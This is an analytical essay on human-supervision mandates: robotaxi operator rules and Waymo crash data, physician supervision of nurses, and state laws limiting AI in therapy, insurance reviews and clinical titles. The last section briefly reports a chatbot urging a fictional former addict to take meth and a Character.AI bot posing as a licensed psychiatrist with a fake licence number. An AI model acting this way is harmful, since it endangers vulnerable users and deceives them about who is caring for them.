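Minneapolis came closest to requiring an operator. Minnesota has no state law on autonomous cars, so opponents could not keep robotaxis out by blocking a bill and needed a new rule. Four council members proposed that every self-driving car carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, with immediate access to the controls, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*. Rogelberg wrote that no other city had proposed such a measure, but Boston had. Supporters cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). The council passed the ordinance, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On October 15, 2026, the council failed to override the veto,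 according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026).

### How safe are driverless taxis?

The strongest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Insurers want to price crashes correctly and have no obvious reason to favor Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places.

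The crash records are hard to compare, mainly because autonomous vehicle companies had to report almost any contact to federal regulators, including scrapes, while the figures for human drivers come from police reports. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In the table below, a ratio of 1 would mean that Waymo's cars crashed at the same rate as human drivers. The 95 percent confidence interval is the range of ratios reasonably consistent with the data.

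| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Crashes with a known, nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Waymo hit a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
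| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The pedestrian and cyclist results are inconclusive because they rest on too few crashes. The absence of deaths doesn't prove much either. Average drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, which means they would have about a 33 percent chance of having none.

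The result depends on the researchers' judgement, because they excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as too minor. But Waymo would match the human rate only if about 139 of those 308, almost half, were reportable crashes that should have been counted. That seems unlikely, especially as the researchers counted every doubtful case against Waymo.

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers, and 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58. Three is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction in these serious crashes is roughly 85 to 99 percent. The larger sample also fills the gaps in the IIHS study, with 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 involving cyclists, compared with 65.

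Waymo has a great deal to gain from these figures, but it took the crash data from mandatory federal reports that anyone can check. The 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent if Waymo hadn't raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The mileage is harder to check because it comes from Waymo in both studies.

These are good results, but they may not hold in New York or Boston. Waymo's figures come from cities with hardly any snow. Unions say the cars can't cope with severe weather, and neither study tests that. Both studies also compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk ones, rather than with the professional drivers whose jobs are at stake. Waymo says no public data exist for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. If those drivers crashed half as often per mile as the average driver, Waymo's 68 percent advantage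 in the IIHS study would shrink to 36 percent, which would still be substantial.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has had its most serious problems. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed section of US 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The California DMV called the freeway operations an imminent hazard and barred them (Popa 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere and said the recent incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

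The finding is more convincing because it came from the DMV, which had welcomed the industry's growth when it opened the state to driverless trucks. It also supports part of the unions' case, that the cars struggle with road hazards and disrupted traffic.

### What a person in the car would add

A human operator could prevent crashes by watching the road and taking over in time, but, as with trucks, attention drifts when people rarely have to act. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed signals, asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of these jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating a job leaves people to watch for rare failures, the part they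 do worst, and takes away the practice they need to step in.

The 2018 Tempe crash, in which Uber's operator was looking at her phone, had other causes too. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected the victim, a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not brake in time. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and some months before the crash it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the woman or hit her less hard.

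Supporters of an operator can fairly cite that last finding, and opponents can reply that the law cannot make a bored person attentive. A rule based on this evidence would limit shift lengths and require a camera that checks where the operator is looking. The terms Rogelberg reports from the Minneapolis proposal were instead a licence, access to the controls and a minimum wage.

Nobody yet knows whether Waymo's cars crash less often with an operator aboard. The company publishes its mileage only for driverless trips, so researchers can count the crashes that happened with a person at the wheel but can't calculate a crash rate for them. Teoh and colleagues want a federal requirement to report mileage every month, separately for supervised and driverless cars. This would help settle the question at the centre of the Boston ordinance, and it would cost far less than putting an operator in every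 car.

The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of how many crashes an operator could prevent. IIHS judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of its 64 crashes. A perfect operator who prevented all ten would have prevented one crash for every five million miles. A car driving 200 miles a day would take almost 70 years to cover that distance. An alert operator might also avoid some crashes that other drivers cause, though a startled one might cause a few.

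Requiring a human operator in each Waymo car would add about $14 to the cost of a trip. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 18 a day for each car. At an assumed $16 an hour for 16 hours a day, an operator would cost $256 a day. Adam Lane, who handles local policy for Waymo, told Fortune that the Minneapolis proposal was a "de facto ban". He has an interest in saying so, but the estimate supports his claim.

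The case for an operator is stronger when the car has already stopped in the wrong place. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today, which says such delays rarely show up in the data that companies report. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that Waymo cars blocked San Francisco streets when a power cut put out the traffic lights in December 2025, and that traffic jams on July 4, 2026, brought more complaints. A person on board could notice a siren behind a stopped car without special vigilance and move the car within seconds.

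Other remedies might work too. Maxwell (2026) reports in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* that Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco Bay Area, introduced a bill in July 2026 to create standard procedures for autonomous vehicles that encounter emergency crews. The bill addresses the hazard without guaranteeing anyone a job, but it is unclear whether a stalled car could be moved as quickly under these procedures as by a person in the driver's seat.

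### Opponents and supporters with other motives

ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that San Francisco's leaders supported Mullin's bill. In 2023, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, complained that robotaxis had gotten in her crews' way dozens of times. Robotaxis don't threaten firefighters' jobs, so firefighters' complaints deserve more weight than the same complaints from a drivers' union. But these complaints are about obstruction and provide little evidence of how often the cars crash.

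Street safety advocates in New York, who mostly want fewer cars, were sceptical of Hochul's plan, which put them on the same side as the drivers' unions. One worry is that cheap robotaxis would add traffic. Teoh and colleagues accept that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit for the whole population. But at the crash rates they found, robotaxis would have to drive about three miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of crashes rose.

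Supporters of robotaxis also include people who need the service. Jefferson quotes Rodney Stanford, from the state's branch of the American Council of the Blind, as saying that robotaxis would obey the law, whereas some human drivers refuse passengers with service dogs. He is concerned with service, so his remark is good evidence of what blind riders put up with now, but not evidence about crashes. Business leaders in upstate New York made a similar argument about places with few buses. Requiring a human operator would not directly prevent robotaxis from meeting either need, but it would make rides more expensive, and some places would probably get no service.

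### What the public thinks

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 71 percent of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. Only 5 percent had ever ridden in one, so most of that unease does not come from experience. A person can also be uncomfortable riding in a robotaxi without wanting the law to require a human operator in it.

Pollsters have asked much less about jobs. In an earlier Pew survey, about eight in ten Americans said widespread use of driverless cars would cost people who drive for a living their jobs, but that does not mean they want a law to prevent it. No published poll appears to have asked whether protecting drivers' jobs is a good reason to regulate robotaxis. The unions can therefore claim public support for caution, but it is unclear whether the public also supports regulation to protect jobs.

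### Eight states and a bill in Congress

New York was part of a national campaign. By early May 2026, labour groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, had blocked bills favourable to autonomous vehicle developers in at least eight states, including Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Matt McQuaid, a Teamsters spokesman, said the union would oppose any bill it considered dangerous that lacked a human operator requirement and a right for communities to make their own rules.

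The unions have been much better at stopping bills than at passing them. Legislators in Minneapolis and California voted to require human operators, but the mayor and the governor vetoed the measures. If no bill passes, the unions win in places like New York, where companies need a new law before they can start, and the companies win in places like Minnesota, where the law doesn't address robotaxis. Neither outcome depends much on the crash data, which were the same in both states.

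Unions seek local rules because a union that loses in one city can still win in the next. Those rules would mean little if Congress passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override many state restrictions. The 2026 draft would also raise the number of vehicles that each manufacturer may sell every year without meeting all the federal design standards, from 2,500 to 90,000. Those standards assume a human driver, and the companies that most need exemptions want to build cars with no steering wheel or pedals, which would leave a human operator with no way to drive.

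## Physician supervision of nurses

In much of the United States, the law requires physicians to supervise nurses who do some of the same work. *Nurse practitioners* are registered nurses with graduate training who diagnose illnesses, order tests and prescribe drugs. *Nurse anaesthetists* give anaesthetics and monitor patients during surgery. Each state sets the scope of practice for both professions. Some states let nurse practitioners work under their own licence, which is called *full practice authority*, and others require a formal agreement with a physician.

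*Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm* (Markowitz and Smith, 2023) counts 34 states that had passed laws granting full practice authority. Other counts differ, partly because states often loosen their rules in stages. *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws* (McMichael and Markowitz, 2023) criticizes the conflicting ways researchers classify these laws.

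Nurse anaesthetists also face a federal rule. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, used to pay for an anaesthetic given by a nurse only if a surgeon or an anaesthesiologist supervised. Since November 2001, governors have been able to exempt their states by writing to the agency that runs Medicare.

### What the physician does and what it costs

An agreement may require the physician to be available for questions, review patients' records and delegate particular tasks. In New York, the collaborating physician can make the final decision when a nurse practitioner and another doctor disagree about treatment, according to *Collaborative practice with physicians*, guidance from NYSED, the state department that licenses nurses. Tennessee requires physicians to review 20 percent of charts every 30 days, according to *The Hidden Cost of Hiring an NP in a Supervision State*,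 a guide from the staffing company DirectShifts. For a nurse who sees 400 patients a month, that is 80 charts, which would take four hours at three minutes each.

Most of this work doesn't require the physician to be in the building. Two nurse practitioners surveyed 1,486 of their colleagues in North Carolina, and 34.8 percent said their supervising physician had never been at the same site in the previous six months, JUCM reported. The researchers presented the survey at their profession's annual meeting, and nurses who resent supervision may have been more likely to answer it. Physicians can also help by telephone, but the survey suggests that the law often results in much less oversight than the word "supervision" implies.

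Nurses or their employers often pay the supervising physician. The average fee in North Carolina is $706 a month, according to Single Aim Health's *Nurse Practitioner Collaborative Agreements in North Carolina*. DirectShifts lists monthly fees of $700 to $1,200 in Florida and $1,000 to $2,000 in Texas, where a cap on the number of nurses per physician raises the price. Both firms do business in this market, so their figures are rough. At $706 a month, one agreement costs about $8,500 a year, and a physician with four agreements collects about $34,000.

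### Money on both sides

Protection from competition may be worth more to physicians than the fees. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and physicians earned less, which suggests that patients or employers were replacing physicians with nurse practitioners. Using insurance claims, they also estimated that stricter rules raise the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16 percent. They found no sign that these rules improved quality or safety.

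AONL's *Study* reports that other researchers found physicians in states with full practice authority provided no fewer services to Medicare patients and received no less money for them. But Medicare sets its own fees, so its records would not show a fall in the prices that private insurers pay.

Supervision also exposes physicians to lawsuits, since a court can hold them liable for a nurse's mistake even if they never met the patient. Markowitz and Smith found that the number of malpractice payouts against physicians fell by 21 to 24 percent after states ended supervision. Physicians' organisations therefore defend a rule that costs some of their members money, which makes their support a little more credible than the fees alone would suggest. The effect is small because a physician who fears lawsuits can usually decline to supervise and still benefit from having fewer competitors.

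Nurses have an equally clear interest in repealing supervision rules. Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues (2022) found that letting nurse practitioners work without physician supervision raised their earnings and led more of them to become self-employed.

### The American Medical Association's campaign

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' organisation, works with state medical societies to stop bills that would give other professions more independence. Its *Scope of Practice 2025 State Legislative Activity* (2025) says that legislatures defeated more than 150 of these bills that year, covering pharmacists, optometrists, psychologists and others as well as nurses. The AMA counted at least 50 bills on nurse practitioners in 19 states, of which 33 failed outright, and 32 bills on nurse anaesthetists, of which at least 20 were defeated.

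These figures do not show how many bills failed because of the AMA, since most bills fail anyway. Markowitz and Smith cite a 2021 count in which only six of 42 nurse practitioner bills became law. But the campaign is well organised. The AMA's Scope of Practice Partnership has given $5.7 million in grants since it began, and the AMA has promised it $1 million a year, according to O'Reilly's article for the AMA's news service, *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*.

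The AMA argues mainly from training. O'Reilly writes that physicians complete 10,000 to 16,000 hours of clinical education and training, compared with 500 to 720 hours for nurse practitioners. The gap is very large, although the second figure covers only graduate study and leaves out any years spent working as a ward nurse. Hours of training are also an indirect measure of safety. They show that a new nurse practitioner has had much less practice at diagnosis than a new physician, but not how much harm results or whether a monthly chart review prevents it. The argument also weakens as nurse practitioners gain experience, since five years of full-time work adds about 10,000 hours.

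Unlike the Teamsters, who talk openly about jobs, the AMA says almost nothing about its members' incomes. It comes closest in *More than 150 scope-creep bills defeated in 2025* (O'Reilly, 2025), where it describes itself as "defending the practice of medicine". The same article cites a survey in which 95 percent of American voters said it was important for a physician to be involved in diagnosis and treatment. Patients who want a physician involved probably expect more than having one read a fifth of the charts a month later.

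Each side also exaggerates the research. The AMA's *Summary of studies on scope of practice* (2025) lists findings that independent nurses may raise costs. Nurses' organisations reply that forty years of research proves that nurses' care is safe. But a 2005 review of the older trials, quoted by the economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen, found that only one was large enough to test whether nurses and physicians gave equivalent care, and that most followed patients for a year or less.

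### Nurses and physicians in the same emergency departments

Patients who see a nurse practitioner often do better than patients who see a physician because they were healthier to begin with. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, found this in emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, the federal health system for veterans. Nurse practitioners' patients left after 120 minutes on average, compared with 175 for physicians' patients, and 0.8 percent of them had a preventable hospital stay in the next 30 days, compared with 1.4 percent of physicians' patients.

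Chan and Chen used the duty roster to remove the difference in patients. Managers set rosters well in advance, so whether a patient arrives on a day with two nurse practitioners on duty or none is close to chance. The health system stopped requiring physicians to supervise nurse practitioners in December 2016, and the researchers studied over 1.1 million visits to 44 departments between January 2017 and January 2020. They compared patients who came to the same department in the same year and at similar times.

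Comparing days with more and fewer nurse practitioners on duty then shows the effect of seeing one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra nurse practitioner raises the share of patients who see one from 10 to 30 percent, and the average visit becomes three minutes longer. Only the 20 percent of patients who switched from a physician to a nurse practitioner can account for the change, so their visits must have grown by 15 minutes on average.

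In this comparison, nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 percent longer and cost 7 percent more to treat, an extra $66 or so each. They also had 20 percent more preventable hospital stays, or roughly two or three more per 1,000 patients. Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths, but the plausible range, from 3.4 fewer to 1.1 more per 1,000 patients, includes a small increase. They calculated that if nurse practitioners treated a quarter of emergency patients, the health system would lose $129 million a year, even though it pays them half as much as physicians.

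Chan and Chen's study, published in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, is the strongest evidence on the AMA's side. The president of the Emergency Nurses Association, who had a profession to defend, criticised its methods and said that it played down nurses' role, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. Chan is a physician, but he and Chen also reported results less favourable to physicians. Their best estimate is that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperforms a randomly chosen physician up to 38 percent of the time. The gap in spending between a good and a mediocre member of the same profession was about three times the average gap between the professions. For the simplest quarter of cases, the extra cost of using nurses was about a fifth as large.

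The study also compares unsupervised nurses with physicians, but a supervision law affects whether nurses have a supervisor. These departments always had at least one physician on duty, and the nurses' patients did no better when the physicians on duty were more capable. If an able physician on site made no visible difference, one who works elsewhere and reads some of the charts later seems unlikely to make much.

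### What happened in states that ended supervision

Economists can estimate the effect of ending physician supervision by comparing changes in states that end it with changes in states that keep it, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose avoidable emergency visits fall from 50 to 44 per 1,000 people in a state that ends supervision, and from 50 to 48 in states that keep it. The estimated effect is a fall of four visits per 1,000, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

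In *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, Traczynski and Udalova (2018) used changes in state laws to study what happens when nurse practitioners can work without physician supervision. They found that independence led to more routine checkups, better care, and fewer emergency visits by people with conditions that regular care can usually control. They attributed the gains to lower administrative costs for nurses and physicians and easier access for patients.

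Markowitz and Smith looked for harm more directly, in a national database of malpractice payouts and disciplinary actions. After states ended supervision, they found no increase in payouts against nurse practitioners or in actions against them for unsafe practice or prescribing violations. That is reassuring, particularly because patients could no longer sue a supervising physician and had more reason to sue the nurse. However, payouts capture only harm that a patient can prove, so they would miss a longer wait or most of the preventable hospital stays that Chan and Chen counted.

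The result most favourable to looser rules for nurse practitioners comes from McMichael (2023), who examined American deaths between 2005 and 2019 in *Supply-Side Health Policy*. He estimated that looser rules prevented 12 deaths per 100,000 people from causes that good health care can treat, or 600 deaths in a state of five million. The figure looks too large, since Dillender and colleagues found that these laws increased nurse practitioners' employment only slightly. Other changes in the same states may explain part of it.

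Two newer studies report less favorable results. Ahn (2026), in *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?*, followed patients in a national survey and found that people with three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more visits a year to nurse practitioners, an increase of 46 percent. Among people with fewer conditions, the chance of a new high blood pressure diagnosis rose by 3.4 percentage points, probably because nurses found existing disease. But patients' physical health scores fell slightly, though by too little to matter medically, and the sicker patients made somewhat more emergency visits.

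Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, studied Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota, which had changed their laws abruptly. Visits to nurse practitioners for primary care rose by 2.7 percentage points in the simplest analysis. After the researchers allowed for differences between counties, the rise shrank to 1 point, which chance could easily explain. They nevertheless wrote that independence "boosts access, utilization, and patient outcomes". Several of them work at nursing schools, and their summary is much more confident than their results justify.

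### Anaesthesia without a supervising physician

The best-known study of nurse anaesthetists is *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010). It used Medicare records of 481,440 hospital stays for surgery from 1999 to 2005, by which time 14 states had opted out of the federal supervision rule. The table shows the odds of dying in hospital, adjusted for the patient's age, sex and race and the complexity of the procedure. The odds for patients of an anaesthesiologist working alone in a state that kept the rule are set to 1.

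| Who gave the anaesthetic | States that kept the rule | Opt-out states, before opting out | Opt-out states, after opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologist alone | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Nurse anaesthetist alone | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Both together | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The odds for nurses working alone barely changed after their states opted out, and the change was not statistically significant. But states that later opted out already had lower death rates for every kind of provider, so they differed from other states in some way that the researchers did not measure. Hospital managers may also have given nurses the healthier patients, which the researchers could not rule out because the records lacked the standard score for a patient's physical condition.

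A larger problem is that opting out changed very little. Between 1999 and 2005, the share of operations in which a nurse worked without an anaesthesiologist rose from 17.6 to 22.5 percent in the opt-out states and from 7 to 12 percent elsewhere, an increase of about five points in each. In the states that kept the rule, these nurses still formally needed the surgeon's supervision, although surgeons by then largely left anaesthesia to whoever was giving it. The study therefore offers some evidence that nurses can work safely without an anaesthesiologist, but almost none that removing the surgeon's supervision is safe, since hospitals seem to have carried on much as before.

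The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists paid for the research. The funding is a smaller problem than the design, because Dulisse and Cromwell plainly reported the lack of change in practice and other researchers can check Medicare records. Their recommendation to drop the federal rule everywhere went further than their evidence.

Most governors who opted out said they wanted to improve access to anaesthesia, but access did not improve either. Eric Sun and colleagues found that patients did not travel shorter distances for several common procedures, including cataract surgery, according to HealthDay's *Opt out doesn't increase access to anesthesia care* (2017). Mathias (2017) summarises other research that found little or no effect on access and an 8.7 percent rise in the cost of inpatient surgery. Sun published in the journal of the anaesthesiologists' own society, but the rule had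 hardly affected hospitals while it was in force, so removing it could not do much harm or good.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare nurses with different alternatives. Chan and Chen's emergency patients would otherwise have seen a physician, but when a state stops requiring supervision, some of the new patients would otherwise have had no care.

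Suppose that 800 people in a county see a physician and 2 percent of them have a preventable hospital stay, while 200 people see nobody and 6 percent of them have one, for a total of 28 stays. Suppose the rate for nurse practitioners' patients is 2.4 percent, 20 percent higher than for physicians' patients. If nurses can practice without supervision and take on 100 of the people who saw nobody, the total falls to about 24. If another 300 people then switch from a physician to a nurse, it rises to about 26. The county could therefore be healthier without the supervision rule even if nurses are worse than physicians at treating the same patient, as the AMA says.

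The effect of ending supervision depends on the setting. Emergency patients are often seriously ill and will see someone either way, so losing a physician matters more. Checkups and blood pressure tests are simpler, and the alternative may be no visit. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because researchers classify state laws differently and measure different outcomes, such as malpractice payouts and death rates. But none of these studies found clear harm from ending supervision in primary care, which is where the AMA's safety claim most needs support.

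### The pandemic as a test

When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, many states temporarily relaxed their supervision rules because they were short of staff. McMichael (2024) treats these changes as a guide to lasting reform. It is hard to learn much about safety from them, because hospitals were overwhelmed, patients were postponing ordinary care, and malpractice claims take years to settle. These problems weaken what would otherwise be a good natural experiment, since states acted quickly and for reasons unrelated to how well nurses had been performing. Hamidi's *Independent Practice, Supervision and Scope*, a lawyer's guide to the Oklahoma rules, says that nurses there worked with more autonomy without immediate safety problems, but few people had time to check for such problems.

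The waivers had more effect on politics. Massachusetts made independence permanent for experienced nurse practitioners at the start of 2021. In a 2022 article, Cuccovia and Heelan-Fancher credited the emergency measures with showing that the change would work, according to *Practice pathways, education, and regulation influencing nurse practitioners’ decision*, which classes the article as expert opinion, the weakest grade of evidence. Kansas suspended supervision in 2020 and abolished it for nurse practitioners in 2022. The AMA had opposed an earlier version of the Kansas bill in a letter, saying it threatened patients' health and safety.

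In Michigan, the governor's waiver lapsed within the year and supervision returned. Bills on nurse practitioners were still before the state's legislature in November 2025, according to the AMA. Oklahoma's measures also lapsed, and legislators took five years to pass a permanent change, which physicians' organisations there had long opposed on grounds of safety and accountability.

New York temporarily exempts nurse practitioners with at least 3,600 hours of practice from the required written agreement with a physician. The 2025 state budget extended the exemption to July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Healthcare Workforce Shortages* (2025). If the state does nothing, the exemption would expire and the requirement would return.

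### Why states drop the rule

In 2025 Oklahoma's governor vetoed a bill to let experienced nurse practitioners prescribe without physician supervision, after vetoing a similar one the year before. This time the legislature overrode him, which California's legislators did not try to do over driverless trucks. Hamidi reports that Oklahoma's ratio of physicians to patients is 39 percent worse than the national average and that all but two counties have too few health professionals. Those figures come from a think tank, but any legislator from rural Oklahoma would know of towns without a doctor.

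A shortage of physicians is not enough by itself to make a state end supervision. Mississippi has one of the lowest ratios of physicians to residents in the country, and bills to end supervision failed there in both 2025 and 2026. The research doesn't explain why states chose differently either, since they all had access to the same studies. Lawmakers may even have expected too much from repeal. Dillender and colleagues concluded that independence has mostly failed to widen access to primary care, because the number of nurse practitioners grows slowly regardless of the law.

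The charge of self-interest does not seem to have decided the matter either. Legislators who thought the safety case was a pretext would have had no reason to keep new nurses under supervision, yet most recent reforms do. Oklahoma requires 6,240 supervised hours (three years of full-time work) and still bars independent nurses from prescribing the most tightly controlled drugs. New Jersey, which relaxed its rules during the pandemic, has now passed a law that requires 5,000 hours and covers only primary and behavioural care, according to the AMA's *April 24, 2026* (2026). Chan and Chen found signs that the gap between nurses and physicians narrows with experience, so a period of supervised practice has some support, though nobody has shown how long it should be.

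The details of these compromises are better evidence of a motive to protect incumbents than the speeches are. A 2025 bill in South Dakota would have let physician assistants, another group of supervised clinicians, work independently after 2,080 hours of collaboration with either a physician or an experienced assistant. Legislators raised the requirement to 6,000 hours, all with a physician. The longer period might protect patients, but excluding experienced assistants is harder to explain by safety alone, and it keeps newcomers dependent on the profession they will later compete with.

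Repealing a supervision law does not always end supervision. Hamidi notes that Oklahoma's hospitals may still require a physician to sign a nurse's orders. A hospital pays for the physician's time and for many of the nurse's mistakes, so it has better reasons than either profession to weigh the cost of supervision correctly against the mistakes it prevents. But hospitals set these conditions partly through medical staff bylaws, and physicians usually have the most say in writing them.

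## Laws that reserve medical decisions for people

States that argued over whether nurses need a physician's supervision now argue over whether software needs a clinician. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026). Some of these laws reserve a task for licensed people, some stop insurers from letting software refuse treatment, and others stop software from posing as a clinician. Organisations of doctors or therapists backed prominent examples of each kind, so all three can be accused of protectionism, but the accusation fits some laws much better than others.

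### Bans on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois forbade anyone to offer therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law, *Public Act 104-0054*, lets therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but bars them from letting it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect clients' emotions, make decisions on its own, or draw up a treatment plan that no professional reviews and approves. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

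Illinois openly gave two reasons for banning AI therapy. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the department that licenses therapists, said the law would protect patients "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. The department had worked on the bill with the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose legislative director called it a win for "both public protection and professional integrity". Both chambers passed the bill unanimously.

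As evidence of harm, the department cited a news report about a chatbot that advised a fictional former addict to take "a small hit of meth". The failure was real and alarming, but one case can't show how often such failures happen. There is also evidence that a carefully built chatbot can help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average among the chatbot's users, significantly more than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is a weak comparison, so the trial does not show that the chatbot is safe unattended or as good as a therapist.

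In Illinois, no amount of evidence would let a company offer Therabot to the public as therapy.

The law also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy, and it defines therapeutic communication as something that happens in a clinical or professional setting. A general-purpose chatbot that never calls itself a therapist may therefore fall outside the law, even though people in distress can talk to it. If so, the ban falls mainly on products sold as a substitute for a therapist. Legislators may have drawn the line there because nobody can license every comforting conversation, but a therapists' association seeking to limit competition would have drawn it in the same place.

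Nevada passed a law in 2025 that bars AI from providing direct behavioural health care, according to Avalere Health's *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare*. Maine followed in April 2026. Its therapists may use AI for administration and some limited support, but not for treatment decisions or conversations with clients, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

### Limits on insurers

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and they save money when they refuse. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims that an algorithm had picked out, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each over two months.

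Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history. The California Medical Association, which represents the state's physicians, sponsored the bill. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas also bar insurers from using AI as the sole decision-maker, according to a news story republished by POZ. The Texas law lets the insurance commissioner audit the software, according to the American Medical Association (2025).

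Physicians also benefit from these laws, because they get paid for treatment that insurers approve and spend time appealing refusals. But the California law restricts only refusals, delays and changes, so software may still approve a request by itself. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, its software approves 850, and a physician needs ten minutes to review each of the others. The reviews take 25 hours. If physicians had to check the approvals as well, the reviews would take 167 hours, and patients would gain almost nothing from the extra 142. A law designed to create work for physicians would have required those extra reviews, but this one is limited to decisions that insurers can profit from at patients' expense.

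Requiring a licensed person to make the decision protects patients from an insurer when they have already seen a doctor and want the treatment the doctor recommended. Applied to treatment itself, nearly the same requirement determines who may offer care at all. Texas, for example, lets clinicians use AI for diagnosis and treatment planning only if they review its output and make the final decision themselves, Avalere Health reports. When licensed professionals are scarce, the first kind of rule prevents a California insurer without enough reviewers from lawfully refusing care, while the second prevents an Illinois patient who can't find a therapist from lawfully buying the software instead.

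The insurance rule can still fail. Doctors had already signed off on Cigna's refusals, so requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. SB 1120 is stronger because it lists what the reviewer must consider, but an inspector would have to check how long the reviews took to know whether anyone had considered those factors.

### Titles and disclosure

A third kind of law restricts what companies may call their software. California's Assembly Bill 489 prohibits AI products from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a health care licence, in advertising or in how the product works, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Targets Misleading AI Used in Healthcare*. The CMA sponsored this bill too, as *State Member Board Briefs* (2026) records, and Mental Health America of California, an advocacy group, supported it out of concern for young people. Oregon bars chatbots from using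 the title "nurse", according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025).

The harm is easy to document. Pennsylvania took action against Character.AI after one of its chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. Professions gain a little from rules against such claims, because a title is worth more if nobody else can use it. But the CMA's second motive hardly matters here, because a company can obey AB 489 and still compete with doctors for patients, and obeying costs an honest company almost nothing.

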